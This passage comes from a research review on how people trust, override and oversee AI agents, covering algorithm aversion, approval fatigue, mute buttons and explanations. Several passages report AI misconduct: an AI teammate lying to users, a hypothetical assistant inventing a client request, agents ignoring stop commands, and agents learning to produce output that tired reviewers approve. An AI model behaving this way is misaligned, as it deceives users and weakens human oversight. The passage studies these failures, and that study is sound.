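- They did not adapt to different ways of working. Some people wanted to shape every slide, while others wanted only the result.
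- Communicating with them was tiring, because users had to put complicated preferences into words and then read long reports of progress.
- The agents were poor at judging their own progress and limits, and sometimes repeated a failing step.

Several participants could not tell whether Operator was working properly or had failed. When it needed a user to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to take over the browser. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Operator also often froze without an error message when a website blocked it. Some users did not realise that anything was wrong, while others blamed their computer's security settings or their own inexperience. Fourteen of the 31 participants met at least one such operational error.

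Uncertainty also stopped some people from using the controls they had. Manus invited users to send more messages while it worked, but some missed the invitation, and others worried that a new message would derail the task or lose their progress. An override doesn't help people much if they can't predict what it will do. One participant asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails".

The study didn't have anyone do the same tasks by hand or with a chatbot, so it can't show that agents confuse people more than those alternatives do. It also didn't test versions of the agents that gave better explanations, so we don't know how much of the confusion these would remove. The results are best read as a detailed description of how confusion arises. OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and some of the specific faults may be gone.

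### What language models add

A pilot can in principle learn all of an autopilot's complicated modes, because engineers defined them. Agents built on language models are harder to predict, partly because their abilities are uneven. One participant in the study watched an agent take longer to remove a block of text from one slide than it had taken to create the other seven. A person who can produce a presentation can normally delete a paragraph from it, so users who expect the agent to work like a capable colleague will predict its behavior badly. After such experiences, some participants thought it would be faster to start again than to ask for a correction.

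Agents also produce far more text than an autopilot. Norman wanted a running commentary like that of a first officer who mentions only what is unusual. Manus recorded its work in a detailed log, in which users struggled to find the important steps because everything looked the same. One called it "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Users may well have missed the reason for an action in the log, just as the 747's crew missed the control wheel showing that the autopilot was correcting. Some users preferred to see only the finished product, while others wanted regular updates so that they could check the work.

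An agent does much of its work before the user sees any result. As Shome and colleagues point out, a vague request to a chatbot may require one more message from the user, whereas an agent may act on the same request by taking many steps, some of them irreversible, across several websites. If the result looks odd, the user has to work out which step caused it. Unfamiliar tools make this harder. Agents in the study sometimes built slides by writing code, which surprised participants who had expected ordinary presentation software and made one feel shut out of the process.

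Updates can make an accurate mental model wrong. Shome and colleagues mention earlier research on this problem but did not test it. The cockpit studies offer more concrete evidence. While Sarter and Woods were running their survey, the airline's aircraft carried three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and 54 reports described entries the computer rejected because the format had changed. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not include the correct format. Pilots were often short of time, and in some cases the problem contributed to the aircraft leaving its assigned altitude. Pilots could look up the small differences between these versions, but a new language model can change how an agent interprets requests, and users may first learn of the change when an instruction they have used before produces a different result.

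### Does confusion fade with practice?

The participants in the agent study were all beginners and might have understood the agents after a few weeks. Shome and colleagues expect some of the difficulties to shrink as users gain experience and models improve, and others to grow with sustained use. One-hour sessions can't test either prediction.

Pilots are a harder test of the objection because they have formal training and use the same system for years. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, published in 1989, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

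Experience helped the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. When asked what the system would do if they told it to climb too steeply, all six trainees and five of the experienced pilots gave a wrong answer or none. Experience helped little with the abandoned takeoff. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the vital step, so at least ten of the experienced pilots did, even if all six trainees were among the sixteen.

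Practice teaches people mainly about what happens often. Abandoned takeoffs are rare, so a pilot can hold a wrong belief about the automatic throttle for years without trouble. Pilots also learned a few methods that worked and stuck to them, which kept them away from the parts of the system they understood least. Many did not know what they were missing, and one participant remarked after the simulated flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience can make people comfortable with a system without making their predictions reliable in an emergency.

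Mode confusion remained a concern after the industry knew about it. Fifteen years after the cockpit studies, the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) was still listing reasons for airlines to pay attention to it, including new kinds of landing approach that rely more on automatic guidance. The list does not show how common the errors were by then.

People who use office agents don't have a pilot's training or a simulator where they can encounter rare failures, so practice may help them less. But their mistakes are usually less urgent, and they can ask a language model why it did something, which pilots couldn't do with a 1990s autopilot. The answer will improve their mental model only if it is accurate.

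Many experienced users deal with confusion by avoiding its source. Pilots told Sarter and Woods that they switched to a simpler control panel when the main computer became too complicated or time was short. Some lost confidence in the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, after it gave commands that seemed abrupt or unnecessary. This is direct but anecdotal evidence that confusion can turn into distrust. Avoidance can be sensible when a simpler tool is enough. According to Aviation Today, some people, including pilots, got so tired of mode errors that they threw away their universal remotes and went back to a separate one for each device.

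## Does being able to override an AI change how people trust and use it?

People who avoid a confusing system lose the help it would have given them. An override might let them keep that help by making them willing to rely on a system they know is imperfect. A series of experiments has tested this idea by letting people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. Because these algorithms only make forecasts, the results are weaker evidence about an assistant that takes actions, such as moving meetings.

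### Why people give up on algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In three of them, participants played a university admissions officer. They read a few facts about a real business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts.

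In the first study, one group watched the model predict the results of 15 students and saw how far off it was. A second group made its own predictions and saw its own errors, a third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own for ten more students would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the tasks about students and 90–97% larger on the tasks about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own, larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own estimates.

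Of the participants who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones, 83% saw the model do better overall. Even these people chose the model less often than participants who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. It cost participants money in the first study, where the model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38.

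The participants' ratings help explain the choice. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for those who had. Seeing the results did not consistently lower confidence in the human forecaster. People who had seen the model perform therefore rated the two about equally, and most people who rated them equally chose the human.

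Pride in their own judgment is only part of the reason people avoid a model after seeing its errors. In the last study, people chose between the model and another participant's predictions, and seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it. They bet on the model more often than people in the first study, who chose between the model and themselves, but comparing results across separate studies is less reliable than comparing them within one study.

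This is distrust in Lee and See's narrow sense, because people trusted the model less than its capabilities warranted. They had seen the evidence and misjudged it, so more of the same evidence would probably not help. The organiser of the moved meeting has even less evidence. She remembers the assistant's bad moves, but nobody shows her how often she would have chosen a bad time herself.

### A small right to adjust

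Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They told everyone that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. Others could change the forecasts a little if they chose to use them.

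Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The table gives the share of people who chose to use the model in each experiment.

| Experiment | Forecasts fixed | Forecasts adjustable |
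|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Maths scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Maths scores, follow-up experiment | 46% | 69% (by up to 5 percentiles) |
| Bicycle rentals, 280 people online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose to use it by more than 20 percentage points every time. In the second experiment, cutting the maximum adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 did not significantly change that share. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than the limit on average, moving them 5 percentiles when allowed 10 and 1.3 when allowed 2.

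People apparently wanted some say in the outcome and cared much less about how much. A person who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can fix very little. Even if she moved every forecast in the right direction, she would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. The result for 2 percentiles therefore rules out the explanation that people chose an adjustable model because they could fix its mistakes and so needed to trust it less.

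People also want some control over forecasts made by another person. In the follow-up experiment, other participants could use a previous participant's forecasts instead of a model's. Being able to adjust those forecasts raised uptake from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the model.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested only adjustment limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so people might be less willing to use the model with a limit of 1, or more willing with a limit of 20. They also warn that people may refuse a much less accurate model however much control they have over it. The participants were students and online workers, and professional forecasters might choose differently.

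Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) asked whether people would also accept an algorithm more readily if they had a say in how it was built. They distinguish outcome control, over how a prediction enters the final decision, from process control, over how developers train the model. Letting people select the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the input factors did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one. This suggests that if the organiser can already change the new time, a long page of preferences might not make her much more willing to accept the calendar assistant.

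Their paper, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control and describes difficulties in reproducing them. The bicycle experiment is therefore useful as a later success, but the effect may be less reliable than four similar rows in a table suggest.

### Why control improved accuracy

People who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate predictions than people who had to accept or reject them unchanged. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 128 bicycles with fixed forecasts and 110 with adjustable ones. A third group, which always saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely, had an average error of 100.

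Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised accuracy mainly because more people used the model. Some people did correct its mistakes, since 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. But the model's average error was about 80, so most people would have done better by leaving its predictions unchanged.

A third maths experiment with 818 people separates these two effects. For the first ten forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or adjust it freely. Everyone had to use the model, so letting people adjust it could not improve accuracy by persuading more of them to use it. The unchanged model was the most accurate, and forecasts that people could adjust freely were significantly less accurate.

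Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgment were off by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, so some of the differences could reflect who chose each method.

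When a system is better than its user, an override therefore persuades some people to use it who otherwise wouldn't, but also lets others change the system's good decisions for the worse. The gain in use disappears if an employer requires everyone to use the system.

A tight limit on users' changes would be harmful when they know something important that the system doesn't. In all of these experiments, the model had the same facts as the participants and combined them better. But the calendar organiser may know that a colleague always visits his mother on Thursday afternoons, although his calendar looks empty. With such knowledge, she is more likely than the participants to improve on the system's decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same exception for forecasters with important information that the algorithm lacks.

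### What control did to trust

Choosing to use a model shows reliance, which is different from trust. The third maths experiment also measured attitudes. After the first ten forecasts, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept it unchanged, but they were not significantly more confident that the process had worked well. Satisfaction did not depend on whether adjustments were limited or free.

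Being able to adjust the model did seem to increase people's trust in it. By the end, people who could adjust it in the first round had more confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves. They were also more willing to give up that control, with 30% choosing to use the model unchanged in the second round, compared with 12% of people who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first.

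Another possible reason for this difference is that people who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how bad their forecasts would be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left these people more inclined to rely on themselves.

The extra trust was mostly deserved, because the model was better than its users. But people gained it from controls that did little to protect them from error. A two-percentile adjustment would presumably have reassured people about a bad model too, at least until they saw its results. The experiments did not test this possibility, which is the main reason to be careful about using them as advice for designers. A vendor could conclude from them that a nearly useless control is a cheap way to win customers.

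The extreme case is a placebo control, which does nothing but can make people feel in charge. Suppose the calendar assistant had a slider marked "Respect my schedule" that was not connected to anything. The organiser might like the assistant better and check it less, but she would be just as exposed to its errors. An experiment that measures only satisfaction can't distinguish this slider from a control that works.

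### A teammate that people could mute

A forecast has no effect until somebody uses it, so letting people change one provides little evidence about letting them stop or undo an action. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation because its AI systems acted on their team's behalf.

In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI systems as teammates. In one kind of question, a moderator read clues that became easier, and any player could interrupt with an answer. An AI could interrupt without asking its team. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption could lose 5 and barred the whole team from that question.

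Teams could mute an AI before the game or between questions, which silenced it for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka", reporting 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

The mute button reliably stopped the AI from answering again, but it could not take back a wrong answer or restore the team's chance at the question. Its value depended on how well the team could judge, from a few past answers, whether the next would be useful.

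Muting seems to have helped. Gor and colleagues estimated how the teams would have scored if the AIs had stayed active, and found that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting them. Those eight got 79% of the gain available to an imaginary team that knew every question and answer in advance. The ninth was a strong team that muted its AIs too aggressively and lost points the AIs would have won.

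Timing was much worse, with only 9% of mutes coming at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had done some damage, and the other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. The imaginary team is a very demanding standard, since no real team could know when the next mistake was coming. The reported average for all mutes, 3.4 questions too early, is also hard to reconcile with most mutes being late, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the errors.

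The early mutes resemble algorithm aversion, since these teams lost a useful teammate after it disappointed them. The late mutes show overreliance. Both happened with the same button and the same people, so an override doesn't predictably raise or lower people's trust.

Teams did not distrust a muted AI entirely. They still saw its suggestions in another part of the game, where they could consider them before answering. A team could distrust an AI's timing when it interrupted and still value its knowledge, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Teams muted AIs more often on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music, and tended to let them answer on literature and military history. When choosing teammates for later rounds, teams also ranked the AIs roughly in order of performance, without being given scores beforehand.

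The tournaments can't show that the mute button caused any of this trust. Every team had the button, so there is no comparison group. The effect of muting on points is also an estimate. Question writers targeted known AI weaknesses, which made muting more useful than it might be elsewhere. Many of the AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. A team with a stronger AI would have less reason to mute it and could lose more points by doing so.

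### Judging one answer at a time

The tournament's other kind of question gave the human players a different form of control. They agreed on an answer without help, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their own answer, take one of the AIs' answers or think of a new one. No answer counted until the players had decided, much as when an assistant waits for approval before acting.

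The teams decided well, improving from 43% correct on their own first answers to 82% on their final answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers with hindsight would have been right 78% of the time, so the people did more than choose between the AI answers. Teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one.

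These averages hide a serious weakness in how teams responded to AI agreement. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time. Agreement usually meant an answer was right, so people were misled when it wasn't. An office that adds a second AI to check the first could have the same problem, because people who see the two agree may stop looking for errors that both systems make.

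Teams that were good at trivia were not always good at using the AIs. Some strong teams relied on them too little and some weak teams relied on them too much, while mid-level teams struck the best balance. Expertise gives people better grounds to override a system, but it can also make them too sure of their first answer.

The format of the game probably helped. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people record their own view before seeing an AI's recommendation, because otherwise they tend to anchor on it. The trivia players did this every time. They also had a reason to concentrate, could talk to each other and answered one short question at a time. Few of these conditions hold for someone who approves an agent's actions for hours.

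### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask for permission before they take certain steps, which in theory protects users from mistakes by giving them a chance to say no. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this protection weakens with use, because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This is known as approval fatigue.

Users are likely to approve an agent's requests without checking them, for several reasons. The user has her own work to do besides supervising, and the agent produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than she can read them. To judge a single step properly, she must remember what the agent has already done and work out what the step will lead to. Most requests are fine, so approving them without reading usually does no harm. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong,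 which is called automation bias.

People who supervise an AI may use shortcuts to decide whether to override it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

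In the calendar example, the benefit of asking depends on how attentive the organiser is. We assumed earlier that her answer always revealed whether she wanted the move. Suppose instead that she notices and rejects only a fraction d of unwanted moves, and never rejects a wanted one. Asking is then better than acting without permission by (1 − p)dC − k, where p is the probability that she wants the move, C is the harm of an unwanted move and k is the burden of answering.

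Take p = 0.95, C = 9 and k = 0.1. Acting alone is worth 0.50 per move on average.

| Share of unwanted moves she catches | Value of asking first |
|---|---|
| All | 0.85 |
| Half | 0.63 |
| One in ten | 0.45 |

If she catches only one unwanted move in ten, asking for her approval is worse than not asking, because the requests interrupt her and prevent very little. She would have to catch at least 22% for asking to be as good as not asking. If she skims each request, k may also shrink, so asking could still be slightly better than acting alone, but she would still lose most of the protection.

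As the assistant improves, she must catch a larger share of its unwanted moves to justify the interruptions, reaching 56% at p = 0.98. But a more reliable assistant also gives her less practice and less reason to look closely, as Bainbridge found with industrial plants. A developer who keeps the same approval requests as an agent improves may therefore be asking people to pay closer attention when they are least able to.

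Fatigue is also hard to detect from approval records. If users want 95% of the proposed moves, a perfectly attentive organiser approves 95% of them, and one who catches only a tenth of the bad moves approves 99.5%. Without knowing how many requests were bad, an employer can't tell whether a high approval rate reflects a tired reviewer or an excellent assistant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. This measures attention directly, but they warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

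Mistaken approvals may also affect later versions of the agent. If a developer treats each approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent can learn to produce what tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not measure how often it happens.

Their paper bases its argument on other people's research, much of it on older automation or chatbots, and on personal accounts by users of coding agents. This evidence makes approval fatigue plausible but doesn't establish how quickly it sets in or how many errors it lets through. They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding.

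The trivia tournaments offer some support for the objection. The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, and teams became much better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed. But players quickly found out which answers were right, and the sessions lasted about two hours. An organiser who approves a bad move may hear about it days later or never, so she has much less chance to learn from her mistakes, and practice may only make her quicker to approve.

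### When an override deserves trust

A person who trusts a system because she can override it is relying partly on herself. Her trust is warranted only if the override would protect her when the system goes wrong, which depends on four conditions.

To override an AI, a user has to notice the override, recognise when to use it, and be willing to use it. Some people who tried Manus were unwilling to use the override.

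People have to use an override in time for it to help. The trivia teams' mute button was easy to find and always worked, but most teams pressed it after the AI had already made mistakes. A short delay before the calendar assistant sends invitations would give the organiser a better chance to stop a mistake than a button that switches the assistant off afterwards. The delay helps only if someone is likely to check the invitations during it.

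An override also has to change the outcome, unlike the slider connected to nothing or the stop commands that some agents have ignored. In the forecasting experiments, letting people adjust forecasts by two percentiles won them over about as well as letting them adjust by ten, so acceptance is a poor test of whether an override works. A better test is to introduce a known error and see whether the override limits the harm.

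Finally, the person using it needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad action, enough attention to look for one and the freedom to say no. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should review an agent's work if they benefit from approving it, and that employers should drop output targets that penalise careful checking. A project manager whose bonus depends on the number of meetings held may approve every move that keeps a meeting on the calendar, even if the assistant presents it clearly.

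An override can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If the organiser receives a clear request ten minutes before each move and the assistant always obeys her answer, the control is noticeable, timely and effective. But it doesn't protect anyone if she approves her fortieth request of the day without reading it. Her five colleagues are then worse off, because they may assume a person checked the new time and have less reason to check it themselves.

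## Do explanations reduce distrust?

An organiser with forty requests to approve could judge each one faster if the assistant gave a reason for it. Her colleagues, who can't override the assistant, would at least learn why their meeting moved. But they might not trust it more. Some of the most direct evidence on trust comes from experiments with simulated cars, where the system acts within seconds and experimenters can change its explanation one sentence at a time.

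### A car that brakes by itself

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically if debris or a jaywalker appeared. One group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

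Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car more highly. Their combined score for how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it was averaged 24.3, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the other students. Students who heard only the reason also felt the least anxious, annoyed and frustrated, and those who heard both messages felt worst.

The messages that people liked did not go with the safest driving. Students who heard both the action and the reason ran over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, while those who heard only "Car is braking" averaged 2.8. Hearing only the reason made no difference to driving compared with silence. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, but the study did not test this. The other five measures of driving, including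 collisions and speeding, showed no significant difference, so the road-edge result could plausibly be due to chance.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of trust, because someone can find a car intelligent and dominant without being willing to depend on it. The experiment is better evidence that people want a system to explain its actions than that they will rely on one that does.

### Before or after the action

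*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied when a simulated self-driving car explained its actions. Each of the 32 participants rode in the car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation beforehand with the option to refuse the action. Participants trusted the car more and preferred it when the explanation came before the action. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ between conditions.

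Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said in DBusiness' *Report: Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much". Du and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar results. Koo and colleagues found in 2016 that advance alerts lowered drivers' anxiety and raised their sense of control, and Forster and colleagues found in 2017 that spoken announcements raised trust. When Körber and colleagues (2018) explained a car's takeover request only after the car had made it, drivers understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly.

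In Körber's experiment, explanations made drivers less confused, but the drivers trusted the car about as much as before. Reducing confusion may therefore not be enough to raise trust, which matters for the claim that missing explanations cause distrust by causing confusion. However, a single experiment could have missed a small effect.

Du and colleagues expected timing to matter because an advance explanation gives the driver time to prepare and makes the action less startling. A later explanation can account for the surprise but can't prevent it. The calendar assistant should send a note before it moves the meeting, since the meeting is two days away and there is plenty of time.

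None of these drivers faced real danger, and the experiments measured whether people trusted the car more, not whether that trust was warranted. A calm voice and good timing might have raised trust just as much in a car that drove badly.

### How much to disclose

Chen and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what a system should disclose, called situation-awareness-based transparency. It has three levels, which for the moved meeting might look like this:

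1. What the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve: "Moving the project meeting to Thursday at four."
2. Its reasoning: "The client can't make Tuesday, and Thursday is the first time when all six calendars are free."
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: "Everyone will probably be able to attend, but one calendar is private."

The order follows the stages of situation awareness, which are noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, similarly counts planned actions, their predicted consequences and the uncertainty of those predictions as part of transparency. It mentions research suggesting that people should also see a system's history or general reliability. For the organiser, a line showing that she had reversed three of the assistant's last twenty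 moves might be more useful than a paragraph on the latest one.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended plans, and the experimenters varied how many levels of information came with them. Operators performed better and trusted the agent more when they received more levels of information, with no sign of a heavier workload. But the agent only gave advice, and the operators could use all the information because they had to choose a plan themselves.

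Kizilcec (2016) tested how explanations affected students' trust in an algorithm that adjusted the grades they gave each other in an online course. Students saw either little information about the algorithm, an explanation of its procedure, or the explanation and the detailed figures behind their own grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but the explanation restored their trust. Adding the figures removed that benefit. Among students who got about the grade they expected, trust did not depend on how much they saw.

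People who were not surprised may have no use for an explanation. The harm from extra detail is harder to explain. The figures may have given disappointed students something to dispute, or they may have been hard to follow. Koo's students also disliked the longer message, although they had about a second to take it in, while Kizilcec's students could read at their own pace. Detail seems most helpful to people who have to make a decision, like Mercado's operators, but no single experiment has compared these situations.

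The organiser and her colleagues may therefore need different explanations. She has to decide whether to keep the new time, so all three levels are useful to her. A colleague who only has to turn up on Thursday probably needs only one line of explanation.

### Explaining a refusal or a lie

The systems discussed so far tried to do what their users wanted. *When Robots Say No* (2025) considers a robot that declines an order because it is urgently helping a bystander. The person who gave the order may not know about the bystander and may conclude that the robot no longer shares the team's goals, which is different from thinking it is incompetent. *When Robots Say No* argues that the robot may have to explain itself to repair trust.

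*I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which an AI teammate raised people's trust by explaining why it had disobeyed an order, but lowered their trust by explaining why it had lied to them.

It makes sense that explanations work differently for disobedience and for lies if trust has several parts. Malle and Ullman (2021) found that everyday words for trust fall into four groups, which describe whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Disobedience is ambiguous, and an explanation can show that it served the team. A lie is a failure of sincerity, and explaining it confirms that the system misled people on purpose. The lie also gives people a reason to doubt the explanation.

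People who lost trust after the explained lie arguably reacted well, and an explanation is useful if it raises distrust that is warranted. Suppose an assistant told the organiser that the client had asked for Thursday when the client hadn't, and later explained that this had seemed the quickest way to get her agreement. She would be right to check everything it told her from then on.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

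Explanations can also raise trust in an AI even when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people solve problems with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve their results further.

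An explanation that makes people accept everything more readily can still be worth having if the system is reliable enough. Take the earlier values, where a wanted move is worth 1 and an unwanted one does 9 units of harm, and suppose that explanations raise the organiser's approval of good and bad moves alike from 80% to 90%. In 1,000 proposed moves:

| Share of moves she wants | Extra good moves approved | Extra bad moves approved | Net effect |
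|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 | +50 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | −100 |

She is no better at telling good moves from bad ones in any row. The explanation makes her more likely to approve moves in general, which helps only if approving was already the right choice. To be useful with a less reliable assistant, an explanation has to raise approval of good moves more than approval of bad ones. It can do this by giving her something to check. "Thursday at four is free for everyone" lets her notice that a colleague is away on Thursdays, while "I found the best time for your team" doesn't.

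Explanations can also make people trust an AI too little. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations made people wary of the AI's advice, so they rejected it even when it was right.

The effect of a flawed explanation also depends on who reads it. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that flaws in the explanations and people's expertise both influenced how much people relied on an AI, and that explanations can deceive users. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) adds that people with different cognitive styles make different decisions when the form of the explanation changes. Looking only at the average effect can therefore miss a group that the explanation misleads.

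### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence rating is a very short explanation. It gives no reasons, but it takes almost no time to read, and an accurate one could show people which advice to check.

Fregosi and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw advice they believed came from an AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The experimenters had scripted the advice to be right half the time, well above the roughly 26% that people in a pilot study scored alone.

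The confidence label was accurate for eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. It was reversed for seven puzzles and showed medium confidence for the other five.

| | Accurate labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
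| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, relative to changing it | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness of the advice, rated from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The middle two rows are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means that people made the harmful choice more often than the good one. Misleading labels therefore did more damage by making people reject correct advice (6.29) than by making them accept wrong advice (0.46). Many of these participants got the wrong answer because the AI had understated how reliable its advice was.

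In the study by Fregosi and colleagues, people apparently followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, which worked well when the labels were accurate and badly when they were misleading. When advice is wrong, a misleading label is by definition a high-confidence one, so the score of 0.46 for misleading labels is also the score for high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were misleading, since they rated that advice as slightly less useful. It is simpler to explain the results by people following confidence, and the small difference in ratings could have arisen because some right answers are easy to recognise once someone points them out.

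All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, but the accurate and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from the puzzles themselves. The confidence that real systems report is also unlikely to be wrong as consistently as the script's was.

A 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, discussed by Fregosi and colleagues, found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was, because people tend to misread probabilities. Copying this is risky in an assistant that acts on accounts and calendars, and the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were already overconfident. Until a developer has checked an agent's stated confidence against its results, it is probably safer not to show it.

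### Explanations and what people learn

How well the organiser overrides the system depends on her knowledge, so it matters whether working with a system that gives explanations increases or reduces that knowledge. *“Good Enough” Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a University of Illinois dissertation, describes two online experiments that varied explanations, control and reliability together.

In one experiment, 526 people used a film website to choose five to seven films to watch. Some saw an explanation that the site had matched them with people who shared their tastes, and saw which of their own ratings had counted most. Some could filter the recommendations and dismiss individual films. For some, the experimenters added random errors of up to two stars to the predicted ratings.

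In the other study, 529 people played a game in which three diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner chose a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. A player could gain at the others' expense by ordering lobster, until the others ordered it too. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish. Some players saw the points it predicted for each choice, and some could adjust its assumption about how often the other diners would copy them. Its advice had one of three levels of reliability.

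Everyone took the same test before and after, either on facts about films or on the rules and strategy of the game. The table shows how each combination of features changed people's estimated learning, compared with a reliable system that had no explanations and the least control.

| Features | Films | Restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| More control | −0.53 | −0.56 |
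| Lower reliability | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Explanations and more control | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Explanations and lower reliability | −0.19 | −0.61 |
| More control and lower reliability | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| All three | −0.31 | −0.58 |

Every combination did worse than the plain, reliable system, but the differences were small, about half a test question at most by Rodriguez's account. The effect of explanations alone on film knowledge was not statistically significant. Learning less did not always mean losing knowledge, since average scores fell from 45.0% to 42.5% in the film experiment but rose from 73.5% to 77.3% in the game.

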